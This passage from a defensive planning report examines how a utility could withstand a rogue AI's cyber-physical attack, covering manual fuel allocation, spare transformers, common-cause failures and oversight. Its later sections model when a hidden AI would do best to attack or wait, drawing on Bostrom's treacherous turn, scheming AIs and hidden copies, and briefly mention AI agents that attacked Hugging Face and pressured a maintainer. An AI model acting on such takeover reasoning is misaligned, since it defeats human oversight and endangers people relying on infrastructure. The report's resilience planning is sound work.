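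Confusion also slowed the response to Sandy. For several days, officials did not know which terminals, pipelines and refineries were working, and agencies produced conflicting reports. An AI could cause such confusion deliberately by reporting that a working terminal was shut, or by sending trucks to a closed one. It could also start panic buying with a false rumour of a shortage.

Attackers who use false orders risk detection, because a driver who arrives at a full tank knows that something is wrong. But the driver's report helps only if someone can act on it, and a dispatcher who trusts the screen more than the driver may ignore it.

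### Allocating fuel by hand

During an emergency, the example utility could stop taking fuel orders and deliver on a fixed round instead, so false orders would have no effect. A paper list would give each site's tank size, hourly consumption, normal delivery day and place in the queue. The driver would check the level with a dipstick, fill the tank and bring back a signed slip. Any change to the round would need the same printed codes that crews use for switching.

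Fifteen deliveries a day are easy to manage on paper. Managing a whole region this way is harder but possible. The terminals around Linden supply about 4,000 filling stations. If each needed a delivery every four days and each delivery took a clerk five minutes to arrange, the work would keep about 11 clerks busy on eight-hour shifts. The clerks would need an up-to-date list before the crisis began and drivers to carry out the plan. A fixed round also adapts slowly when a generator fails or a site gets its grid power back, so someone should revise it each day using the signed slips.

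The clerks would also need to know which terminals were working. After Sandy, the City of New York proposed monitoring fuel facilities with automated sensors and computer systems. That makes sense for storms, but an AI could falsify the data. A daily visit or radio call from a named person at each terminal would be slower but harder to fake.

### Power at the terminals and agreed priorities

Terminals with their own generators could have released some of the fuel that sat in the region's tanks after Sandy. The terminal at Inwood has since installed automatic backup generators. In case of an AI attack, staff should also be able to start the generators and load trucks by hand. Terminal generators use little of the fuel stored beside them, but they break down like any others, so a terminal that many sites rely on needs at least two. They also can't refill the tanks when pipelines and refineries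 have stopped, but they provide time to restore grid power to those facilities.

Priorities agreed in advance would have saved time in 2012. New York aimed to supply emergency responders first, then private fleets needed for repairs and relief, then the public. Doctors and nurses eventually got priority at filling stations. One hospital told the HHS Office of Inspector General that this should have happened earlier, and another said it should also have covered pharmacy and cleaning staff.

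A written list also lets terminal staff refuse a forged order that moves an unknown customer to the front. But every company wants to be on the list, and if too many have priority, it no longer settles who gets fuel first. The regional authority should therefore agree on an amount of fuel for each customer as well as a rank, and keep signed copies of the list at the terminals.

### Using less diesel

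Reducing consumption helps every site, whatever the AI has done to the supply. The table uses the earlier formula and assumes that fuel use falls in proportion to the generator's load. In practice, fuel use falls somewhat less, because an engine burns fuel even when it produces little power.

| Example utility | Without deliveries | With deliveries covering 55% of full-load use |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | 4 days | 9 days |
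| Solar panels supply 30% | 5.7 days | 27 days |
| Load cut by half | 8 days | Fuel no longer sets the limit |
| Both | 20 days | Fuel no longer sets the limit |

With deliveries at the level seen after Sandy, halving the load would help more than any realistic increase in tank size. Some sites can do this by switching off heating, lighting and office equipment. Others could run the generator for 12 hours a day and use batteries for the rest, which would also reduce wear. Even with the extra risk of 90 separate starts, a well-maintained generator run this way for 90 days would have about a 46 percent chance of finishing without a failure, compared with 27 percent if it ran continuously.

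Solar panels and batteries need no tanker, terminal or payment system, so they protect against most failures in the fuel supply chain. But the panels produce little in winter, and software usually controls the equipment that connects them and the batteries to a site. An AI might reach that equipment if the manufacturer can update it remotely, so a company that counts on solar power should choose equipment that works without a network connection and test it while disconnected.

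Natural gas is less attractive as a substitute for diesel. An NREL comparison found gas generators slightly less likely than diesel ones to fail in an outage, but the result depends on assumptions about the security of each fuel supply. Gas kept flowing through the major pipelines during Sandy, but an AI that attacked the pipelines' control systems could stop the supply to many gas generators at once. A diesel generator would still have the fuel in its tank.

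## Planning for physical damage combined with a cyberattack

Running a network by hand takes working equipment as well as fuel, crews and trustworthy readings. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power within hours because the attackers had not damaged the transformers or lines. A company facing an AI adversary also has to plan for hired people wrecking equipment while the digital controls are down, because manual switching can't repair a broken transformer.

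### What crews cannot do by hand

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because the lines then waste less of it. Transformers raise the voltage first, and others at substations lower it in stages before the power reaches homes. A transformer has coils of copper wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core back and forth, which produces a voltage in the other coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the change in voltage, so with 1,000 turns on one side and 100 on the other, 110,000 volts become 11,000.

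This process needs no software, so a transformer can keep working through a cyberattack. If it is wrecked, however, a crew can only send power by another route, and the equipment on that route must be able to carry the extra load. Suppose a substation has two identical transformers, each running at 60 percent of capacity, and one fails. The other would have to run at 120 percent, so the crew must disconnect a sixth of the demand or risk losing the second one too.

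### Waiting for a new transformer

In the second quarter of 2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer, the large kind used in substations, according to *Mind the gap*, an analysis by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The wait was 143 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear, which includes circuit breakers.

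Estimates from 2026 of the wait for grid equipment vary widely. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers, citing PwC analysts. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026) gives waits of up to two years, four times as long as before 2022. The American Public Power Association cites a Wood Mackenzie figure of 18 to 36 months for critical electrical components. Some of these figures are averages and others are maximums, and they cover different equipment.

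Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, denies that there is a shortage. He told POWER, for its article *Transformers in 2026*, that he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar suppliers. He profits from persuading them to buy elsewhere, and POWER found his claim difficult to validate. But even 12 months is about four times, and 128 weeks about ten times, the 90 days that the fallback must last if the AI is running on several cloud providers.

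Large transformers take so long partly because manufacturers build them to order. A unit made for one substation may have the wrong voltage or size for another, and each must meet technical standards and pass tests. Materials also limit production, since only one American company makes the special steel used in the cores, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Wood Mackenzie expected a 30 percent shortfall of power transformers in the US in 2025, even with imports providing 80 percent of the supply, according to T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand* (2025). An AI could lengthen these waits by disrupting shipping or payments, without attacking a factory.

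Forecasters disagree about whether the shortage will ease. Boucher and colleagues expect the shortfall in power-station transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030, helped by new factories and weaker support for renewable energy. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect acute shortages of transformers and other grid equipment by 2030. A utility that needs more spares should therefore order them now. It can also keep old transformers that still work as spares when it replaces them. Some companies already refurbish older units while they wait for new ones, pv magazine reports.

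### Four attacks and their repairs

Four attacks on electricity networks in the United States and Germany give some idea of what a company can repair.

| Attack | Customers who lost power | Time until supply returned |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | No widespread outage | Not applicable; repairs took 27 days |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | 45,000 | About 4 days |
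| Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 | About 60 hours |
| Berlin, January 2026 | 45,000 households and over 2,200 businesses | About 100 hours |

The attack on the Metcalf substation damaged 17 transformers and cost its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, more than $15 million. Most customers noticed nothing because grid operators rerouted power. The company then planned to spend about $100 million on substation security, and American regulators began requiring grid owners to identify their most critical substations and plan how to protect them.

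In Moore County, attackers disabled two substations on a Saturday evening. Crews worked around the clock, replaced several large pieces of equipment and restored power to every customer by the end of Wednesday, according to Duke Energy (2022), which owns the substations. ENR's *Duke Restores Power, Hardens Grid After Substation Attack* (2022) dates the restoration to Thursday and shows workers from a neighbouring electricity cooperative helping with the repairs. Ordering such equipment from a factory takes longer than four or five days, so Duke must have had replacements in stock or got them from somebody who did.

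In written answers to Congress, Duke Energy (2023) put repairs to the two substations at $4.55 million and had no estimate of the wider economic loss. It planned to spend $535 million over four years on additional security for its substations in six states, which customers would pay for through their bills. Spending so much more to protect a whole network than to repair two substations makes sense only if the next attack might be much worse or damage equipment that nobody can replace quickly.

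The January attack in Berlin was arson against a cable bridge. About 100,000 people and 74 care homes lost power, and around 40 soldiers joined the relief effort, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research centre. Federal prosecutors investigated a left-wing extremist group (Sexton, Inayatullah and Jones, *Germany news*, 2026). If that group was responsible, a small group without a state's resources can cause a blackout lasting several days.

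The grid company, Stromnetz Berlin, restored supply in stages. It reported that on the second day it reconnected 4,000 households and 180 businesses by switching them to other parts of the network, and that by 6 January all 74 care homes had power again while about 24,700 households were still waiting. The last customers got power back after the company connected a temporary line (Stromnetz Berlin, *Electricity is now restored for everyone*, 2026). By 10 January it had added a second temporary line for additional security, but it expected the permanent repair to take months.

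A company running by hand could do the rerouting, though more slowly. The rest of the work would be harder than it was for Duke or Stromnetz Berlin, which both had help from other companies and no reported cyberattack slowing them down. Each physical attack also damaged only one or two sites, so crews could concentrate on them.

### Combined attacks so far

The clearest case of a cyberattack coinciding with physical attacks on a power grid happened in Ukraine on 10 October 2022. Russian military hackers probably opened breakers at a company's substations and caused an outage on the day Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure, including in the company's city. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), an investigation for the security firm Mandiant, reports that the hackers may have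 had their tools ready up to three weeks earlier, which suggests they might have been waiting for a particular moment.

If the hackers had picked a day at random from those three weeks, they would have had about a 5 percent chance of picking the first day of the strikes. That suggests coordination, but they may have spent the time testing their tools or waiting for permission. Proska and colleagues say they lack the evidence to assess a possible link, so coordination is an inference from the timing. They also noticed that the hackers erased data in the company's office network two days later but left the control system alone, which could mean that different teams were working without a common plan.

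Nobody has established how much the cyberattack added to the damage. In The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023), Mandiant's Nathan Brubaker said that the strikes led to emergency shutdowns lasting several hours, and that his team could not separate the effects of the strikes from those of the hack. The case therefore shows that both kinds of attack can happen on the same day, but not that the combination is worse than missiles alone.

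The coordinated attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 were entirely digital. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, they targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers, whose only aim was destruction, damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms. This cut the grid operator's remote connection to the farms, but they kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the destructive program.

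CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reported in August that the campaign had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. A turbine and a water treatment system stopped, but the operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. The evidence for coordination is stronger in Poland than in Ukraine, because the attacks came on the same day and the attackers used the same destructive software against the manufacturer and the large heating plant. CERT Polska noted that the attacks came during snowstorms and freezing weather, but did not claim that the attackers chose the date for that reason.

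The cyberattack on wind farms in Poland caused no deaths from cold, and the farms had to replace control equipment but no transformers. If people on the ground had also destroyed transformers that day, operators could not have undone the damage by acting quickly. Because a cyberattack can damage control equipment, a utility should keep spare controllers as well as spare transformers.

Russia has used both hackers and saboteurs in Europe, but the security company Recorded Future thinks it has very likely not yet fully combined them against NATO countries. The company's *Preparing for Russia's New Generation Warfare in Europe* (2026) describes the campaign so far as largely opportunistic, although the number of sabotage operations quadrupled from 2023 to 2024. Recorded Future expects Russia to combine different kinds of attack more often over the next two years. This forecast gives utilities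 a reason to prepare for combined attacks even if they doubt an AI will ever attempt one.

### When the main system and the backup fail together

A company with two ways to operate a breaker may think it is very unlikely to lose both. If its digital controls and its manual fallback each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

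That figure is too low if some causes disable both. Safety engineers often use a simple model in which each system fails with chance *p*, and a share *s* of those failures comes from common causes. The chance that both fail is then about

*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)²

The first term covers common-cause failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If 30 percent of failures have a common cause, the result is 0.03 + 0.07², or about 3.5 percent.

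| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both systems fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| All | 10% |

Losing both the control computer and the manual switch to one fire at a substation is a common-cause failure. So is losing the transformer they both control, since neither is any use without it. Keeping the manual switch in another building would help against the fire but not against the loss of the transformer.

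An attacker can create the same problem by choosing when to attack. Suppose the manual fallback is unavailable one day in ten because crews are away or equipment is under repair, and an attack on the digital controls has a 10 percent chance of working. An attack on a random day then has a 1 percent chance of leaving the company without either system. If the attacker knows when the fallback is unavailable and waits for such a day, the chance rises to 10 percent, even though neither system has become less reliable on average.

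The maximum is 10 percent only because the example gives the cyberattack a 10 percent chance of working. Against a well-funded organisation of expert-level AI copies, a company should assume that the digital controls will fail. An attack on a random day would then have a 10 percent chance of disabling both the controls and the fallback, and would almost certainly disable both if the attacker chose a day when it knew the fallback was down. The staff rota and the maintenance schedule can reveal those days, so the company should keep both on paper where it can and avoid having many crews away at once.

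### How many attacks an AI could coordinate

An AI would probably be better at planning a combined attack than at carrying it out. It could study a network, compare thousands of schedules and change its plan within minutes. Recorded Future blames poor coordination between services and rigid command structures for some of Russia's difficulties in Ukraine, and an AI might avoid both. Its copies would not have to compete for budgets as rival agencies do, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face still duplicated a lot of work.

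An AI would need people, materials and secrecy for the physical part of the attack. Hired saboteurs are unreliable, as Russia has found, and obtaining equipment can leave traces. The AI could not retry a failed physical attack as easily as a failed login, because the failure puts every other site on guard.

The need for secrecy protects a company much better against a large attack than a small one. The next table extends the earlier estimate for 120 recruits to smaller plots and a higher reporting rate. It again assumes two people per site and uses invented rates.

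| Sites attacked | People needed | No warning if 1% would report | No warning if 5% would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 92% | 66% |
| 8 | 16 | 85% | 44% |
| 60 | 120 | 30% | 0.2% |

An attempt to wreck all 60 of the example utility's substations would probably leak, but the company has only three spare transformers, and four successful attacks would use them up. If half of the AI's attempts succeed, eight attempts have about a 64 percent chance of producing at least four successes. Allowing for the chance of a warning lowers that to 54 percent at the lower reporting rate and 28 percent at the higher one. These figures depend on the assumptions, but they suggest that a company can't rely on a plot leaking before it does serious damage.

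The attacks could also be spread over several months instead of happening on the same night. When a replacement takes two years, four losses over that period use up the spares just as surely. The AI would need fewer people at any one time, but the first attack would warn the company, which could then guard its remaining equipment.

### What three spares can cover

At best, the example utility's three spares can replace three destroyed transformers. Suppose each of its 60 substations has one transformer and serves an equal share of its 400,000 customers, or about 6,700. If ten transformers are destroyed, seven have no replacement, and about 47,000 customers lose power unless crews can supply them by another route. About as many customers lost power in Moore County, but these customers could wait two years for it to return instead of four days.

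The spares may not fit every substation. Suppose two of them fit only the 40 larger substations and the third fits only the 20 smaller ones. The company can then replace any single transformer, but not every pair, because both might be at smaller substations. If the losses were random, the spares would cover 89 percent of cases in which two transformers fail and 46 percent of cases in which three do. An AI that knew the inventory could choose a combination of transformers that the spares can't replace. The company should first work out which spare fits which site, then consider buying future transformers in as few types as possible.

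Ordinary breakdowns also require spares. If each transformer has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the company should expect 1.2 failures during a two-year wait for replacements. Three spares would cover these failures about 97 percent of the time, so three may be a sensible number for a company that expects no attack. But if an attack used up all three, there would be a 70 percent chance of at least one more failure before new transformers arrived. With a six-month wait, as was more typical before 2022, the chance would have been 26 percent. A company with three spares that wants to keep one for ordinary failures can count on only two for replacing transformers lost in an attack.

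An attacker may also go after the spares. If all three are in one yard with a 20 percent chance of being lost, the company has a 20 percent chance of losing them all. If it keeps one in each of three yards, each with an independent 20 percent risk, the chance of losing all three falls to 0.8 percent, although the chance of losing at least one rises to 49 percent. An average of 2.4 spares survive either way, but dispersal makes losing all of them much less likely, provided that no single password or paper list gives access to all three yards.

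Guarding spares takes fewer people than guarding every substation. Keeping two guards at a site around the clock takes eight people working 42 hours a week. Guarding all 60 substations would take 480 guards, four times the number of switching staff, while guarding the three storage yards for spares would take 24. Adding the ten substations that matter most to hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges would bring the total to 104. That is still a lot for a company of this size, so it may have to rely on fences and walls in normal times and arrange for police or soldiers to help in a crisis.

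### Sharing spares with other companies

In a spare-sharing scheme, companies agree to hold a set number of transformers that fit one another's networks and to sell or lend them to a member that loses its own. The Edison Electric Institute has run one in the United States since 2006. Its members must sell a spare to another member whose substation terrorists have destroyed or disabled if the President has declared an emergency. Other schemes keep a central stock for companies that pay a subscription.

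Sharing spare transformers helps most when one company suffers all the damage. If ten companies each hold three compatible spares, one of them could in principle replace 30 transformers using the whole pool. If an AI destroyed four transformers at each company, the group would have 30 spares for 40 losses. Each company might also keep its own spares for fear of another attack. As with borrowed crews, the example utility should count on shared spares only if the agreement specifies how to divide them when every company needs them.

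An AI attack could also delay the start of the sharing scheme. If the scheme requires an act of terrorism, people may argue about whether it applies when nobody knows who is responsible, and the participants in RAND's exercises found attribution difficult. A simpler rule would depend on the damage, for example by allowing sharing when a company has lost more transformers than it can replace. Two people who know each other should confirm every release in person, because otherwise an AI could use a forged request to send the region's spares to the wrong place.

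### Repair crews and power islands

A stored spare is no help until a crew moves and installs it. A large transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so it needs special vehicles and a road that can carry them. Suppose a crew needs five days to install one. A single crew would take 15 days to finish three sites, while three crews working at the same time would take five. The company should have contracts with hauliers and specialists who have not committed to serve other utilities at the same time, and it should rehearse at least one move.

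The company can't simply reassign its switching staff to repairs, because everyone else depends on the readings they take and the manual switching they do in substations. Repair crews should use the same meter checks and printed codes as the switching crews.

Staff should decide beforehand which sites get the first spares. In Berlin, care homes had power again while thousands of households were still without it, and a written order of priority would let a company do something similar without arguing about it during the outage. The order should allow for changes, because a substation that normally serves a hospital can wait if crews can supply it from elsewhere.

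Some customers may not have to wait for a replacement transformer if crews can create a power island, a part of the network that runs on local generators while disconnected from the rest. This differs from isolation, which cuts data connections. An island is most useful when a town has lost the transformer that links it to the high-voltage grid but still has its local lines and smaller transformers.

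Suppose the town normally uses 10 megawatts and its generators can produce 3. Crews first have to disconnect at least 7 megawatts of demand, then start the generators and reconnect customers in small groups. Somebody has to watch the frequency throughout, because it falls when demand exceeds supply, and the generators may then shut down. Crews can do this without a central computer, but they need to have practised it. The Polish farms kept producing while connected to a working grid, but many wind and solar installations shut down when the surrounding grid fails, so this doesn't show that the farms could supply an area cut off from the grid.

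An island running on diesel would need steady fuel deliveries for as long as the transformer is missing, which could be two years. A small hydroelectric plant, or solar panels with batteries and controls that work offline, would suit a long-term island better. Even with these sources, most of the town's normal demand would stay disconnected, so the company would have to choose between supplying a few vital customers continuously and supplying everybody for a few hours a day.

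## Accounting for an adversary that waits

A company can have enough crews, fuel and spare transformers when an assessor visits and still fail two years later, because the AI can choose when to attack. By then some of the staff who know the manual controls may have retired, and the AI may be more capable. An AI that goes quiet during an attack has to wait days or weeks, but one that has not attacked yet could wait for years without anybody knowing to look for it.

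Test results go out of date even without an attacker. Suppose the example utility passes a test of its manual fallback in January and then makes one change a month, such as installing a new relay or reorganising a depot. If each change has a 3 percent chance of breaking something the fallback needs, the chance that January's result still holds is 69 percent after a year and 48 percent after two. An attacker who can see the changes can wait for a damaging one.

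### Cooperating until it can win

Tests of an AI's behaviour may also reveal little about what it will do later. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an imagined long period in which smarter machines cause fewer accidents. Driverless vehicles crash less often and military robots do less unintended damage, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable AI in a closed environment and release it because it behaves well.

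While an AI is weak, it has a reason to cooperate even if its goals conflict with ours, because people could switch it off. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason and may strike without warning, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

The AI need not have planned this from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time it can do so only by being helpful. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It would have passed all the earlier tests without deceiving anyone.

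Bostrom's treacherous turn argument establishes that good behaviour can be misleading, but not how often it is. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar Danaher compares the argument to one some believers use to answer the problem of apparently pointless suffering, that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. He thinks Bostrom reasons similarly, because the possibility of a treacherous turn stops us from concluding that an AI is safe however well it behaves. Danaher is sympathetic to worries about AI and does not claim to refute them. He thinks the comparison might reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity, or might give people another reason to share it.

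Good behaviour is evidence that an AI isn't hostile if a hostile one would sometimes slip up. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is hostile and waiting. If such an AI would give itself away in 1 percent of tests, 100 clean tests lower the chance to about 4 percent. If it would never give itself away, the chance stays at 10 percent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the one that put pressure on a software maintainer, left plenty of evidence, so tests can probably still catch many of today's models. But a more patient agent would not appear in the records of such incidents.

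### Human attackers who waited for years

Human intruders have already shown this kind of patience. In February 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a warning about a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon. The agencies confirmed that the group had broken into several communications, energy, transport and water organisations, mainly through their office networks. They found signs that it had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

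After getting in, the hackers did little except study the network and return to make sure they still had working logins. In one confirmed case, they had reached a control system and were in a position to reach a second. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. They worried that it would do so during a crisis or war.

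This is strong evidence that an intruder can stay hidden in a utility's office network for years, but it is only a partial guide to how a rogue AI would behave. A government can wait a decade because it expects to still exist by then, whereas a developer may retrain or retire an AI model within months. A government would also probably attack during a political crisis, when utilities might already be on alert, but an AI waiting to become strong enough could attack when they had no reason to expect it.

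We also don't know what Volt Typhoon's access would have achieved. The agencies inferred the group's purpose from its preparations, and access to an office network doesn't by itself let an attacker keep the power off while crews close breakers by hand. The agencies also found the group, which shows that an attacker who waits risks being discovered.

### When waiting pays

An AI that waits may lose its chance. Its developer may detect its plans, retrain it to have different goals, or replace it with a newer model. A rival AI with other goals may become strong enough to win first.

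Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs in this position, which conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. It contrasts them with more dangerous misaligned AIs created later. According to a summary of the post, early schemers might have no other good options, so it might make sense to pay them to reveal themselves and cooperate. An AI that expected to win by waiting would have less reason to accept such a deal.

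Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of success if it attacks now and a 30 percent chance if it attacks in 24 months. Each month, there is a chance *r* that it loses the opportunity for good. If it waits, its overall chance of success is

0.30 × (1 − *r*)^24

and waiting pays if this is more than 5 percent. All the figures are invented.

| Monthly risk of losing the opportunity | Chance it still has the opportunity after 24 months | Chance of success if it waits | Better choice for the AI |
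|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 24% | Wait |
| 5% | 29% | 9% | Wait |
| 7.2% | 17% | 5% | No difference |
| 10% | 8% | 2% | Attack now |

Doubling the monthly risk from 5 to 10 percent therefore makes attacking now the AI's best choice. Its best chance of success falls from 9 to 5 percent, rather than to the 2 percent it would have if it still waited. That is still a useful gain for the defenders, and an attack now would meet the staff and equipment that the company has just tested.

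Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled a similar choice for an attacker with a secret way into somebody else's computers. They call the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone its persistence, and the chance that it will still work after use its stealth. The attacker knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake in future years, and sets a threshold above which to attack. The value *V* of the secret is then given by

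*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

where *p* is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, *G* is the average gain when they do, *S* is stealth, *P* is persistence, and *w* reflects the lower value of gains that come later.

In one of their examples, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. With a persistence of 10 percent, the attacker does best to strike immediately, even on a roll of one. If the secret is certain to last until the attacker uses it, it does best to wait for a four or higher. The monthly risks of 5 and 10 percent in the AI example correspond to yearly persistence of about 54 and 28 percent.

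Axelrod and Iliev found that high persistence, low stealth, and rare events with very large stakes all favour patience. When the stakes never change, the best policy is to attack at once, which is why they expect criminals who sell stolen card details to be less patient than governments. An AI's takeover attempt would probably have low stealth, because a failed one would prompt people to search for the AI. In their model, the stakes vary at random, whereas an AI may expect to become stronger, which gives it another reason to wait.

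Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offers an alternative to Axelrod and Iliev's model because several of that model's quantities are difficult to measure. Nobody can measure them for a rogue AI. These models can help a planner judge whether a safeguard makes waiting more or less attractive, but they can't predict the date of an attack.

### Copies and like-minded successors

The calculation changes if the AI has copies. Suppose ten copies are hiding in different places, each with its own 10 percent monthly risk of losing the opportunity. The chance that at least one lasts 24 months is about 56 percent. If a single survivor would have the full 30 percent chance of success, waiting gives the AI about a 17 percent chance overall, which makes waiting the better choice.

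This works only if finding one copy does not expose the others. If it does, ten copies are worse for the adversary than one, because the chance that investigators find none of them in the first month is only 35 percent, and it keeps falling. A company or developer that finds a hostile copy should therefore quickly tell others what to look for. The copies may behave alike, so a test that catches one may catch many.

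A successor with similar goals also makes waiting more attractive. Bostrom points out that an AI might not mind being shut down if it expects its programmers to build another with much the same goals. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures them, so that they trust the next system more. Suppose again that the monthly risk is 10 percent, but that half the time a like-minded successor takes over with the same prospects. This halves the effective risk to 5 percent, and waiting is again the better choice.

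Developers may be able to make this less likely. A reader's comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests varying the training data, and the order in which models receive it, so that successive misaligned AIs are less likely to share goals. This method is untested. A utility can't control how developers train models, but it can avoid assuming that replacing an AI with a newer version removes the danger.

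### Handing over control without an attack

In the example, the AI's chance of success rises from 5 to 30 percent partly because the AI becomes more capable and perhaps self-sufficient. Part of the increase may also come from people becoming less able to manage without AI, and a utility has more influence over that. If the later chance were only 15 percent, waiting at a monthly risk of 5 percent would leave the AI with about a 4 percent chance of success overall, less than the 5 percent it would have by acting immediately.

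*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people may give up control to AI without any attack. It claims that they will willingly put AI in charge of important systems and will by default miss any chance to take them back. MIRI campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, but the essay is part of a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

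| Objection | MIRI's answer |
|---|---|
| People will keep AI out of crucial systems | They already connect it to whatever they can, because it works and makes money |
| People will keep control of what it does | Those who insist on understanding its decisions will lose to those who do not |
| People will remove it if it acts in ways they don't understand | They will not agree that there is a threat |
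| If that fails, people will shut down large parts of the grid or economy | This needs even more agreement, and many would suffer from it |
| People will act in time | The danger will always be disputed, and going back will cost more each year |

MIRI is probably right that AI will enter crucial systems. It mentions that Google used AI in 2016 to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent, and argues that such gains soon become the expected standard. The most capable AI would also be the most useful, so people would have the strongest reason to connect it.

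The argument that competition makes it hard to keep control of AI is less convincing for a utility. MIRI compares two investment firms with equally good AIs. One checks every recommendation, while the other follows them blindly and makes much more money because it can trade faster. But many electricity companies have no competitor for the same wires, and their regulator can let them charge customers for the cost of checking. They also have a safety reason to check, because a bad switching order can kill somebody. A utility therefore doesn't have to drop its checks to survive, though pressure to cut bills may still lead it to drop them gradually.

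MIRI illustrates how hard a shutdown would be with a story about Thomas Edison. After his death in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. The story supports MIRI's claim about whole countries but is weaker evidence about a single company. The example utility can disconnect its own AI tools today without anyone else's agreement, provided it can still run the network without them.

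For a utility, MIRI's strongest argument is that AI becomes harder to remove once people rely on it. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI would mean 100 more deaths a week, so it no longer looks like a return to normal. An electricity company that relied on AI to prevent outages would face the same choice. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) notes that prominent AI companies have called for slowing down their own development, so MIRI may be too pessimistic about whether anyone will urge caution. However, calling for a slowdown is much easier than deciding to remove a tool that works.

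If MIRI is right, a manual fallback might never come into use, because the AI would perform well and everybody would trust it.

### How dependence makes reversal harder

Pendleton and colleagues wrote their paper, published on 3 December 2026, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They say AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, transport and communications, and compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They add that AI also depends on infrastructure, since it needs electricity, water and telecoms.

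Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human workers, leaving "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". They therefore want operators and governments to act now, before the development of AI models and their use in infrastructure make mistakes difficult and prohibitively expensive to undo. This supports part of MIRI's argument from a more moderate starting point, since they want utilities to gain the benefits of AI safely. It is a forecast, though, and how quickly people lose the ability to intervene will vary by company.

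Other groups describe the same trend. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says that AI systems that act without human oversight are rapidly being built into American government, defence and infrastructure. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says AI is already embedded in critical infrastructure and calls for better protection of the AI sector. Both papers argue for policies, so neither is a neutral measure of how far the trend has gone. Their proposals could also have a drawback, because the better a country protects its data centres from interruption, the harder it may be to interrupt a rogue AI running in one.

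Skills can become scarce even before AI takes over the work. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) warns that workers may not train for jobs they expect to disappear, and employers may stop offering the training. Its example is COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use but few people learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments going, which worked because enough of them were still available.

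Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), a South African opinion article, distinguishes being able to overrule an AI from being able to work without it. An operator may be able to switch the AI off, but if nobody has practised the task by hand and the other sources of information are gone, doing so only removes something the staff depend on.

### What an assessor should check

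An assessor can check whether the company is becoming an easier target and whether an intruder would have a good chance of staying hidden, even though they can't find out what an AI intends to do in two years.

#### Repeating tests after changes

The company should repeat the relevant part of a test whenever it changes something the fallback depends on. If it tests every January and replaces its relays in February, it has an untested fallback for 11 months. The repeat can be small. After a relay change, a crew could visit one altered substation, disconnect the network and operate a breaker by hand. A new version of an AI tool also counts as a change, even if the supplier calls it minor, because it may behave differently. Staff should keep the dates of surprise tests on paper, like the rota.

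#### Setting limits on dependence

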